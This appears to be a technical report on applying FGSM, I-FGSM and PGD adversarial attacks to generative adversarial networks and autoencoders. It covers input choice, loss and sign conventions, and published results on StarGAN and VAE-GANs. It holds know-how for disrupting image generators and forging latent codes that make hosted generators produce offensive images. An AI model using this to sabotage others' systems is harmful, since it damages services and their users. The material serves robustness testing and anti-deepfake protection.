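# Fast Gradient Sign Method attacks on generative adversarial networks as a test of robustness

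## What FGSM does and what a GAN is

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a way to find a small change to a neural network's input that makes its output much worse. It calculates how the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, changes with each input value. It then moves every value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers, where success is easy to define. For example, an attack succeeds if the network labels a picture a gibbon when it still looks like a panda to people.

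A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other so that one learns to produce convincing images. Some GANs create images from scratch, while others take a photograph and return an altered version, for example with blond hair or a smile. Because these GANs output an image rather than a label, an attacker can't aim for a wrong label and usually tries to make the output very different from the image the GAN would otherwise have produced. The term "disruption" refers to both the resulting damage and the perturbation that causes it.

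### The best small change to an image

Treat an image as a long list of numbers x, one for each pixel in each colour channel. The attacker may add a perturbation η to it, on the condition that no entry of η is larger than some limit ε in either direction. That limit is the budget. For changes this small, a straight-line approximation of the loss L is a reasonable place to start:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g · η

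Here g is the gradient of the loss, the list of slopes that give how fast L rises as each input value rises. The dot product g · η is a sum of terms gᵢηᵢ, and each term involves one input value only, so the attacker can solve the problem one value at a time. With ηᵢ confined between −ε and ε, the most that gᵢηᵢ can reach is ε|gᵢ|, and it gets there when ηᵢ equals ε with the same sign as gᵢ. Put all the entries together and the best perturbation is

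η = ε · sign(g)

with a predicted rise in the loss of ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. That is the whole method.

FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves just as far as one that affects it strongly. Only a value whose slope is exactly zero stays unchanged. The steps are equal because the limit applies to each pixel separately, and a smaller change to one wouldn't allow a larger change to another. Computing the gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, using the same backpropagation that trains it. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official PyTorch tutorial, describes FGSM as the reverse of training, because it adjusts the data to raise the loss while holding the weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights to lower the loss on fixed data. The last step is to clip any value outside the legal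 range so that the result is still an image.

Tiny changes to an input can matter because their effects add up. For a purely linear score, w · x, where w is a list of fixed weights, the straight-line approximation is exact, and the perturbation moves the score by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.001 and ε is 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Each value then contributes only 0.00001 to the score, but the contributions all have the same sign, so together they move the score by about 1.97.

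Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each value moves by +0.01 or −0.01 at random, with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical total movement then grows with the square root of the number of values, whereas under FGSM it grows with the number itself. Here the noise produces a movement of about 0.004, which is 443 times smaller than FGSM's. Doubling the width and height of the image, with weights of the same size, would quadruple the effect of FGSM but only double that of the noise. A network that withstands random noise may therefore still be vulnerable to FGSM.

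In the FGSM paper, Goodfellow and colleagues give the same argument in general form. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score grows by εmn, while the per-pixel limit stays the same however large n gets. (The paper prints the perturbation here as sign(w), without the ε, but the total includes it.) They also propose that real networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear ones, which later evidence supports only in part. The method doesn't depend on that explanation. It needs the gradient to be a useful guide over a distance of ε, which can be checked by running the attack.

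The results in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" are now mostly of historical interest, but they are the reason FGSM caught on. The paper tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, against a maxout network, a type of classifier whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after a change of a quarter of the full range, because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank. The paper used a much smaller ε for a photograph of a panda, which was misclassified as a gibbon at ε = 0.007, corresponding to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The cleanest test was a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s, because the linear argument holds exactly for such a model.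 Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

In a control experiment, a maxout network trained on images with random ±ε noise added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images, barely better than the ordinary network's 89.4%.

These percentages depend on the classifier as well as on FGSM. Inkawhich attacked a different MNIST classifier with the same budget, ε = 0.25, and got a milder result. Accuracy fell from 98.7% on clean images to 32.5%, so the classifier got about 67% of the images wrong. Accuracy fell unevenly as ε increased, dropping a little over two percentage points between 0 and 0.05 but 22 points between 0.15 and 0.2.

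### Taking the step more than once

FGSM measures the slope once, at the original image, and then jumps the full distance. If the loss surface bends along the way, the slope at the start is a poor guide to the end. The obvious repair is to take a small step, measure again, and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method; most later papers call it I-FGSM. Starting from x₀ = x, the update is

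xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + a · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

where a is the step size and ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient at the current image. The clip function pulls each value back into two ranges at once: within ε of its original value, and within the legal range of pixel values. Say a pixel starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the budget is 8. It can wander between 92 and 108, however many steps the attack takes. A pixel that starts at 250 can go down to 242 but up only to 255. To move towards some chosen target instead of away from the right answer, the attacker measures the loss against the target and subtracts the step.

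Kurakin and colleagues compared the two attacks on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The iterated attack took steps of one unit on the 0-to-255 scale. Even at the smallest budget they tried, 2 units, the single-step attack halved their classifier's accuracy. The iterated attack did better at budgets below 48 units. It also left the pictures more recognisable, because a single step always adds noise at full strength.

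Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds one more ingredient, a random start. The attack first moves the image to a random point inside the budget and then applies the same update as I-FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + a · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

where Π, the projection, replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For a per-pixel limit that is just clipping. They treat every such attack as an attempt at one problem, which is to find the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible, and on this view FGSM is the crudest attempt, a single step.

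Because PGD starts from a random point, a tester can rerun it to check whether it got stuck. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times for each of five images, and the runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers on small images, so the conjecture may not hold for generators.

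The names I-FGSM and PGD are not always used consistently. Some authors use PGD for any iterated attack with a projection, whether or not it starts at a random point. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020), the paper that brought these attacks to face-editing GANs, follows a clearer usage in which I-FGSM starts at the original image and PGD starts at a random point within the budget.

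### Generator and discriminator

GANs and FGSM both appeared in 2014, in papers with the same first author. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real training data and not from G. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve.

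The training game has a single value function:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is an average over real images x and is high when D gives them a high probability of being real. The second is an average over generated images and is high when D gives them a low probability of being real. Training adjusts D to raise the total and G to lower it. In practice, each round of training draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, improves D by one gradient step, draws fresh noise, and improves G by one gradient step. Early on, the generated images are so bad that D rejects them with near certainty, which makes the gradient for G almost zero, so "Generative Adversarial Nets" recommends training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. In the ideal case, G ends up reproducing the distribution of the training data exactly, and D returns one half for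 every image.

During training, the gradient runs backwards from D's output, through the pixels of the generated image, into the weights of G, so G has to be differentiable from end to end. The gradient can therefore also be computed at G's input, which is all that FGSM requires. The discriminator isn't needed after training, because the generator produces images by itself and an attacker can measure the damage on those images directly.

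The GAN of 2014 starts from random noise, so it has no input image for an attacker to alter, but image-to-image GANs do. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) presented pix2pix, the best-known early example, which turns an input image into a corresponding output image, such as a map into an aerial photograph or a sketch of edges into a photo. Its discriminator receives both the input and the output, so it can penalise an output that looks realistic but doesn't match the input. When the discriminator received only the output, the generator produced nearly the same picture for every input. The training loss also includes a term that pulls each output towards the correct image pixel by pixel, and the generator has "skip" connections, which carry fine detail such as edges directly from its input side to its output side.

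Pix2pix was also supposed to keep some randomness. In early trials, the generator learned to ignore the noise. The final version gets its randomness from dropout, which switches off units at random, but its output still varied only slightly between runs. This makes testing easier, because if the same photograph gives almost the same output every time, a large difference between the clean and perturbed outputs must come from the perturbation.

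Later GANs include CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs, and StarGAN, which takes a face and an instruction about which attribute to change, such as hair colour or age.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM uses the gradient, which can't be computed without the network's weights. It is therefore called a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the whole system. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes any defences in that knowledge. NIST acknowledges that assuming an attacker knows this much is very strong, but explains that testing under this assumption shows how a system holds up against a worst-case adversary.

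With black-box access, at the other extreme, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box access falls between the two, but definitions differ. NIST uses the term for a range of partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Ruiz and colleagues use it more narrowly, for an attacker who knows the model and all its weights but not what happens to the image before the model receives it, such as blurring. The narrow definition is more useful for GANs, since someone who downloads a public face editor can easily blur a photo before editing it.

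A black-box attacker can still use FGSM by training a substitute model, computing the perturbation on it, and applying that perturbation to the real target. The attack works if the perturbation also fools the target, which is called transfer. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) tested this on classifiers of digits and clothing, using a substitute trained on only 150 real images plus synthetic ones that the target had labelled. The perturbations cut the targets' accuracy by up to 70%.

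### Three kinds of paper with the same keywords

A search for FGSM together with GAN returns work on three different problems, and the ambiguous vocabulary makes them harder to tell apart. "Adversarial" in a GAN refers to the contest between its two networks, while in "adversarial example" it refers to an attacker. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, warn that "adversarial training" can mean either the ordinary way of training a GAN or a defence in which any model trains on perturbed inputs. In this report, "adversarial training" always means the defence.

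In the relevant work, the attack targets the GAN. Ruiz and colleagues perturb a photograph, feed it to a GAN that edits faces, and measure how much the perturbation changes the edited picture.

Other papers use a GAN to attack a classifier. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) trains a generator that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. A discriminator keeps the perturbed image looking natural, while the target classifier supplies the loss that trains the generator to mislead it. Such papers use FGSM as a baseline. In the 2018 paper, FGSM took 0.06 seconds to make 1,000 attack images, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the trained generator and more than three hours for the slower optimisation methods. More recently, *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) sets FGSM beside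 a GAN that produces attack samples from scratch, with both attacking a classifier.

Samangouei and colleagues instead use a GAN to defend a classifier. Their method searches for the noise vector z whose generated image G(z) is closest to the incoming image, then gives the classifier G(z) in its place. A generator trained only on clean images should be unable to reproduce the attacker's perturbation, so G(z) should not contain it. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that got through this defence half the time.

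Papers can be sorted quickly by what they measure. If the main result is a classifier's accuracy, the GAN was used for attack or defense, and the result doesn't measure the robustness of GANs themselves. Some recent work fits more than one category. *I2VShield* (2026) protects photographs from unwanted manipulation, as the attacks on face editors do, and creates that protection by training a generator against a discriminator. However, the model it disrupts, which turns images into video, is not a GAN.

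### Why anyone attacks a generator

The original motive for attacking face editors was protection. Ruiz and colleagues imagine someone who wants to post a portrait without letting strangers alter it. That person adds an invisible perturbation to the photograph before publishing it, and anyone who later runs it through the editor gets a picture so visibly spoiled that it is useless or at least recognizable as altered. Researchers have since pursued the same aim against newer editing software. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) cites the papers on disrupting GANs alongside work on protecting images from diffusion models, the type of generator that came after GANs.

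The other motive is to find out which systems are fragile before someone relies on them. In medical imaging, for example, *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) looks for imperceptible distortions that make a neural network add nonexistent features to a reconstructed scan. This weakness is worth knowing about even if nobody suspects sabotage.

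A perturbation that ruins every output is a success for someone protecting a portrait, but a problem for an engineer who hoped to ship the generator. The engineer owns the model and can test it white-box, against the worst case. The portrait's owner has to choose one perturbation in advance, without knowing which editor a stranger will use or what will happen to the file before it reaches that editor.

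## Choosing which input to perturb

A tester can apply an FGSM step to any input whose gradient they can compute. In a GAN system, that input could be a photograph, an image fed to an encoder, a list of random numbers, or an image given to the discriminator. The formula is the same for each, but what counts as a small perturbation or a failure differs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists the outcomes an attacker might want from a trained generator: the intended picture at low quality, a particular picture chosen beforehand, or any output unlike the original.

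### The source image

Most tests perturb the source image of an image-to-image GAN. The tester submits x + η in place of the photograph x. Ruiz and colleagues count the attack as successful if a person would notice the damage and distrust the image's source.

The budget ε keeps its usual meaning. If it is small, the photographs x and x + η look alike and show the same face, so a robust editor should return nearly the same picture for both, and any large difference is a fault. The tester still has to look at x + η as well as G(x + η), because if the perturbation visibly spoils the photograph, the tester learns little about the generator.

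If the generator also takes an instruction, as StarGAN does, the attack does not change the instruction, because the person using the editor sets it. The tester should still report which instruction they used.

### The image given to an encoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. A VAE-GAN adds a discriminator during training, which makes the rebuilt images sharper. The correct output of such a model is its input, so a failure is easy to recognise.

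Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagine two people who save bandwidth by sending each other codes instead of pictures. An attacker puts an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes it, compresses it and sends the code, which the receiver's decoder turns into a request for money. The attacker does not tamper with the code.

They tried three attacks, which differ in where the loss sits. For the classifier attack, they froze the VAE-GAN, trained a small classifier to read digits from its codes, and perturbed the image until the classifier read the digit they wanted. This turns the problem back into the familiar one of fooling a classifier. Another attack uses the model's own training loss, altered so that it compares the rebuilt image with the reconstruction of a chosen target image. The latent attack ignores the rebuilt image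 and works on the code alone, by minimising

‖z_target − E(x*)‖

where E is the encoder, x* is the perturbed image and z_target is the code of the target image, or the average code of many images of the target digit. It is fast because it never has to run the decoder.

In their main experiments, Kos and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, a standard form of gradient descent, instead of FGSM. They minimised a weighted sum of the attack loss and the distance between the original and perturbed images, running Adam for 1,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1. The weight on the distance penalises large changes but does not cap them, so the size of the perturbation depends on the attack and is not fixed in advance. They also had to retune this weight. On MNIST it was 0.001 for the classifier attack and 1 for the other two attacks, and on SVHN, a collection of photographed street numbers, it was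 10 for the latter two attacks.

An attack counted as a success if the rebuilt image was classified as the target digit when passed through the encoder and classifier again. The table gives the results with zero as the target. The percentages are ranges because some starting digits were easier to turn into a zero than others.

| Attack | Root-mean-square pixel change, MNIST / SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 images, MNIST / SVHN | Rebuilt as a zero, MNIST | Rebuilt as a zero, SVHN |
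|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.120 / 0.032 | 277 / 274 | 29–90% | no effective setting found |
| Model's own loss | 0.131 / 0.043 | 734 / 895 | 97–100% | 0–6% |
| Latent | 0.105 / 0.051 | 236 / 242 | 96–100% | 48–71% |

The classifier attack is the most instructive of these because it shows that a code the classifier labels as the target digit may not decode to that digit. With 4 as the target, the added classifier labeled every perturbed MNIST image a 4. But none of the rebuilt images passed as a 4, whatever the original digit, and most looked like a 5. When a classifier is added to a generator to make it easier to attack, the generator's images are therefore a better measure of success than the classifier's labels.

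The MNIST results are weak evidence that the other two attacks perform equally well. For one set of target images, the paper reports the same success rates for both attacks, to the second decimal, for every pair of digits. It calls this expected, but two different losses are unlikely to agree so exactly. On the other datasets, the better attack depends on the data. On SVHN, about 85 of 100 images from the latent attack were convincing zeros when judged by eye, compared with about 5 of 100 from the attack using the model's own loss. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has no natural classes to count, but the attack using the model's own loss gave slightly better-looking results there.

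Kos and colleagues report FGSM only in their appendix, because the slower optimisation had worked much better. They applied it to the model's own loss and aimed for any wrong digit. Of 100 MNIST digits, the VAE-GAN rebuilt two as a different digit (a 6 became a 0, and a 9 became a 4), and a plain VAE rebuilt none. For FGSM through the added classifier, they show pictures but don't count successes. They report no FGSM run on the latent loss, which gave the strongest attack overall with Adam, so the weak results may be due as much to the choice of loss as to the single step.

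A VAE's encoder normally outputs a mean and a spread, then draws the code at random. They used the mean as the code, which removes chance from the comparison, but most attacks still succeeded when they sampled. They also tried untargeted attacks, which push the code as far as possible from its original value. These usually failed because the distance can grow without limit and soon outweighs any penalty on changing the image. PGD avoids this problem because it sets a hard limit on the change to each pixel.

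### The random code

In a generator that starts from noise, the tester can perturb the list of random numbers z. The step becomes z + ε · sign(g), where g is now the gradient with respect to z. However, ε now limits the change to each number in z, and no longer limits the change to each pixel.

A latent code has no correct output, unlike a photograph, whose correct output stays the same when it is perturbed with a small ε. Two neighbouring codes are different samples, and a generator that turns one into a face with a slight smile and the other into a face with a broad smile is working properly.

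A code of 100 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, typically has a length (the square root of the sum of the squares) of about 10, and two independent draws lie about 14 apart. An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 has length 1. Even if every number moves away from zero, the code's length grows only to about 10.8. Roughly one ordinary draw in eight is longer than that, so the attack has replaced one legitimate sample with another.

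*Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) makes a similar point about normalizing flows, which are generators that can also run backwards, from an image to its code. In a flow, a PGD search within a small distance of a code is a search among images that belong to the data. The paper uses this search to mislead a separate classifier. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) also searches z for images that a classifier gets wrong, and uses the method to break Defense-GAN. Such results measure the classifier's robustness, since the generator is working correctly.

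The distance between two codes is also a poor guide to how different their pictures are. In *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues worked on StyleGAN, a face generator that first converts z into an intermediate code. They moved the intermediate code away from its starting value while keeping the picture almost unchanged. A face-recognition program measured an average distance of 0.33 between the faces in each resulting pair, where anything below 1.2 counts as the same person.

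In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) attacked the latent codes of VAEs with up to ten signed-gradient steps. They call the attack PGD, but it starts at the original code, so this report classes it as I-FGSM. Their step size was 1 and their MNIST budgets ranged from 0 to 1, so a single step could use up the whole budget, making the attack similar to plain FGSM. On all three of their datasets, the reconstructed images looked less like the originals as the budget grew. When the target was an all-black image, a budget of 1 made the MNIST model's output almost entirely black. They warn that a budget on latent codes no longer represents the scale of the pixels.

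How much of this applies to a GAN depends on the kind of damage. Lu and Chen consider a code sent from an encoder to a decoder, where the receiver should get one particular image and any other is an error. In a noise-driven GAN, no particular image is correct, so a drop in similarity doesn't by itself show a failure. An all-black output would still be a failure, because it isn't a digit. A test on z must therefore measure whether the output is still a plausible image.

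Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, asked exactly that. They picked a target image that the generator had no business producing, such as a shoe for a generator of street numbers, and searched for a code whose output came as close to it as possible. They minimised

d(target, G(z)) + ρ(z)

where d is the mean squared difference between the two images. The penalty ρ grows when the numbers in z stop looking like ordinary random draws, judged by their average, their spread and a few higher moments. This replaces the budget: the code may go anywhere, so long as it still passes for a random one. The search used Adam, not FGSM, and began from a random code.

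The targets were 128 images of handwritten characters, faces, shoes and everyday objects. The attack worked well against DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the squared error averaged 0.0106 with codes of 100 normally distributed numbers and 0.0037 with codes of 512. The lower figure is equivalent to a typical pixel error of about 15 steps out of 255. The attack also found a code for every target against ACGAN, which receives a class label as well as a code, even though the defender fixed the class, but the errors were larger. A DCGAN trained on digits with coloured backgrounds was more resistant. Its error never fell below about 0.038, which Pasquini and colleagues connect to the lack of variety in its training images. GANs with a ResNet architecture were also more resistant, even when the training images were varied.

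The forged codes' pass rate on a statistical test for random draws was 100% in most settings and never below 99%. Genuine codes should fail more often, about one time in twenty, because the test ran at the 5% level. A defender who collected many codes from the same user might therefore notice that none failed.

These results show that bad codes exist among the plausible ones, but not that they lie close to a typical code, because the search had no limit on distance. An example from Pasquini and colleagues suggests how the codes are arranged. They took a GAN trained on faces and moved in a straight line from an ordinary code to one that produced an MNIST digit. The hair and the highlight on the forehead gradually deformed into the digit. When they moved between two forged codes, no faces appeared.

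An FGSM test of z can borrow their idea. It would start from many ordinary codes, perturb each one with an FGSM step, check that the new codes still pass for random draws, and count the outputs that no longer look like faces, or whatever the generator is meant to produce. It would also need the same count for the unperturbed codes, since GANs produce some bad images from ordinary noise too. The loss could use the discriminator's score as a proxy for plausibility.

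A test that perturbs the latent code z matters most where an outsider can choose z. Many services sample z themselves, and for them the rate of bad pictures from ordinary codes is more relevant. Pasquini and colleagues point to web applications that let users supply input to the model, directly or indirectly, and often run the generator in the user's browser. An attacker could make such a site produce and store offensive pictures under its owner's name. The owner might be able to prevent this by checking the outputs, but not by checking the codes.

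### The discriminator's input

The discriminator is a classifier, so FGSM can be applied to it as to any other, and the attack can succeed. In *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) found that the generator sometimes produces images that act as adversarial examples for the discriminator during training. The discriminator's weakness is therefore a problem for GAN training, so Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019) perturb its input during training in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*.

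Most developers discard the discriminator after training. Fooling it then has no effect on the images users get, and a high success rate against it is not evidence that the generator is fragile. The success rate may also be a poor measure of the discriminator itself. Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training*, explain that when generated images become realistic, the discriminator is in effect training on real images labelled "real" half the time and "fake" the other half. It may then give every image the same score, or memorise the real training images and reject everything else.

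A few systems keep the discriminator after training. Valvano and colleagues work on models that outline parts of the heart in MRI scans. They kept the discriminator stable by training it on deliberately corrupted outlines until the end of training, then used its score to correct the model on each new scan. On one dataset, this raised the average overlap with hand-drawn outlines from 71.2 to 72.4 out of 100. An attacker would have to perturb the scan, because the discriminator's input is only the outline. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) describes using 1 − D(x) directly as a score for how abnormal an image is. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) uses the discriminator to flag images that someone has perturbed to mislead a classifier. FGSM on the discriminator's input is the right test for detectors like these, where a wrong score is a real failure.

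| Input | Who controls it in practice | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source image | The photograph's owner before posting it, or anyone who uploads one | A visibly spoiled output from a photograph that looks unchanged |
| Image given to an encoder | Whoever supplies the picture | A rebuilt image that shows something else |
| Code sent from encoder to decoder | Anyone who can interfere with the transmission | A rebuilt image unlike the one sent |
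| Random code z | Usually the service; the user, if the service accepts codes or runs the generator in the browser | An implausible output from a code that passes for a random draw |
| Discriminator's input | Usually nobody after training; whoever submits the image, if the discriminator serves as a detector | A wrong score on which some decision depends |

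## Choosing the loss when there is no label to get wrong

Against a classifier, FGSM can raise the training loss, which compares the output with the correct label. A GAN that turns dark hair blond has no label, and usually no single correct picture. *Attack Deterministic Conditional Image Generative Models for Diverse and Controllable Generation* (Chu, Xing and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is also difficult to design an attack loss that matches the one a GAN was trained on. Most attacks therefore use the distance between the output and a chosen reference image r as the loss.

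### Choosing a reference image

An attack that pushes the output away from r tries to solve this problem:

maximise L(G(x + η), r), with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here L is a distance between two images, most often the squared error, the sum of squared differences between corresponding values. An attack that pulls the output towards r minimises the same distance under the same limit. Ruiz and colleagues set out both versions in 2020, and the formula has hardly changed since. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026) uses a distance such as squared error under a per-pixel limit. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (Baek, Seo and colleagues, 2026) defines the general problem as making the outputs for the clean and protected photographs as different as possible.

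Ruiz and colleagues use the clean output G(x) as their reference, which is the usual choice. Pushing the output away from G(x) makes the edit look as unlike the normal edit as possible, which they call the "ideal" disruption. They also call G(x) the "ground-truth output", a term that is easy to misread because G(x) is only what the generator normally produces, including its mistakes.

The reference can also be the input x. A nullifying attack pulls the output towards x, which cancels the edit, while pushing the output away from x tends to spoil the picture. Alternatively, the attacker can pick a target, such as an all-black image, and pull the output towards that.

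Some tasks have a known correct answer. For example, to test a model that sharpens small photographs, a tester can shrink large ones and compare the model's output with the originals. Raising the loss then makes the model more wrong, as it would with a classifier. Chu and colleagues call such tasks well-posed, because the input largely determines the output. Filling in the hidden part of a face is ill-posed, since a happy mouth and an angry one may both be acceptable.

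On an ill-posed task, a large distance from the reference shows that the output changed, but the output may still be a good picture. Chu and colleagues attacked LaMa, a model that fills in missing parts of images, to push it away from its usual output and get more varied results. The images lost little quality, as LaMa's FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, rose only from 50.4 to 53.0.

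### Checking the sign

Adding the FGSM step pushes the output away from r, and subtracting it pulls the output towards r. The published equations are easy to get wrong here. Ruiz and colleagues present their FGSM and I-FGSM formulas as attacks that pull the output towards a target. Their I-FGSM formula subtracts the step, as it should, but their FGSM formula is

η = ε · sign(∇L(G(x), r))

and they add this η to the image, which pushes the output away from r. They then advise using the negative gradient to push the output away, which is right for I-FGSM and backwards for FGSM. The workshop version by Ruiz and colleagues has the same signs. Someone who copied the FGSM formula for a nullifying attack would exaggerate the edit instead of cancelling it.

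Other papers put the minus sign inside the loss. For example, *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation* (2025) defines its loss as the negative squared error between the two outputs, so lowering the loss increases the difference between them. The safest way to check the sign is to take one very small step and see whether the distance from r changes in the intended direction. A full-sized step is less reliable because it can overshoot.

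### Why the clean output gives FGSM no direction

The squared error is the sum of (G(x + η)ₖ − rₖ)² over all output values k. A small change to input value i changes output value k at a rate Jₖᵢ, which is one entry of the Jacobian J. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss for input value i is therefore the sum over k of 2(G(x + η)ₖ − rₖ)Jₖᵢ. For all the input values at once, this is

g = 2Jᵀ(G(x + η) − r)

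The bracketed term is a difference image that shows how far each output value is from the reference. Multiplying by Jᵀ, the transpose of J, carries those differences back to the input pixels that influence them. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, J has about 39 billion entries, but backpropagation computes the product without building J.

Now let r be the clean output G(x), and start at the clean image, where η is zero. The bracket is then G(x) − G(x), so the gradient is zero. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the image unchanged. The gradient is zero because the loss is a distance, which cannot fall below zero, and the clean image already minimizes it.

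Any smooth distance that is smallest when the two images match also has a zero gradient at that point. Baek and colleagues list two alternatives to squared error, a perceptual distance called LPIPS and the distance between the identities that a face-recognition network finds in the two images. Both have the same problem when measured from the clean output, so FGSM has no gradient to follow. A classifier rarely has this problem, because its loss has a nonzero gradient even when it gets the label right.

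A tester may not notice the problem, because the computed gradient may not be exactly zero. Two runs of the generator can differ because of rounding or because dropout is still on. The sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full-sized step, so the attack can appear to work even though its direction is arbitrary.

One solution is to use another reference, such as x. Another is to use a loss that needs no reference. Chu and colleagues suggest the variance of the output's pixel values, which usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image. The most common solution is to keep G(x) as the reference but calculate the gradient at a slightly different image, x + η₀.

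### How the start decides the step

For a small start η₀, the output changes by about Jη₀, so the gradient is approximately

g ≈ 2JᵀJη₀

The direction of the FGSM step therefore depends on η₀, which the tester usually picks at random. A generator with two input values and two output values is enough to show the effect. Let

J = [[3, 1], [1, 0]]

where each inner bracket is a row. If the inputs change by a and b, the outputs change by 3a + b and a, so the squared output change is (3a + b)² + a². With a budget of 0.05, the most damaging choice is to move both inputs by 0.05 in the same direction. The table shows what FGSM does from two different starts. In both cases, it uses the start only to find the signs and then applies the full step to the clean image.

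| Start | Gradient at the start | Perturbation chosen | Squared output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.01, 0.02) | (−0.08, −0.02) | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.0425 |
| (−0.01, 0.032) | (−0.008, 0.004) | (−0.05, 0.05) | 0.0125 |

The two starting points differ by only 0.012 in one value, but the second leads to less than a third as much damage as the first. A tester who ran FGSM once from the second would conclude that the generator was more robust than it is.

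Recalculating the gradient solves the problem. At (−0.05, 0.05) the gradient is (−0.70, −0.20), so both inputs should decrease. The first is already at its limit, but the second can move from 0.05 to −0.05. With a step size of 0.01, I-FGSM makes this move in ten steps, and the damage grows with each step.

In this example, if the start is equally likely to be anywhere within the budget, only about one start in 120 leads to the worse perturbation. But a real image has nearly 200,000 values, each with its own sign, so two starts will rarely give the same sign for every value.

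Chu and colleagues measured this sensitivity on LaMa, starting from five sets of random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0000001. With a sign-based step, the resulting updates differed by an average of 0.0039, about 150 times the difference with an ordinary optimiser. They welcomed this variety because they wanted different pictures from the same input. In a robustness test, it is a reason to run FGSM from several starts, keep the most damaging result for each image, and report the number of starts.

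Testers should also report which point they add the step to. Adding it to the start in the first row and then clipping gives (−0.05, −0.03) and a squared output change of 0.0349, compared with 0.0425 when it is added to the clean image. A step of 2ε from the start, followed by clipping, always uses the full budget.

Ruiz and colleagues mention a random start only for PGD, and they don't explain in their code's README how FGSM starts. Their FGSM attack away from the clean output still did considerable damage, so the gradient it used can't have been exactly zero. Either they started slightly away from the clean image, or some small numerical difference gave the attack its direction.

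### Comparing references on StarGAN

Ruiz and colleagues tried five combinations of reference and direction on StarGAN, using faces from CelebA. For every attack, whichever reference it used, the table gives the mean squared error between the clean output G(x) and the disrupted output. The original label is "L²", but the values can't be root mean squared errors, because some are smaller than the corresponding mean absolute errors, which a root mean squared error never is.

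| Attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a black image | 0.336 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
| Towards a white image | 0.362 | 0.694 | 0.666 |
| Towards random noise | 0.409 | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Away from the input | 0.319 | 1.444 | 1.354 |
| Away from the clean output | 0.335 | 1.574 | 1.480 |

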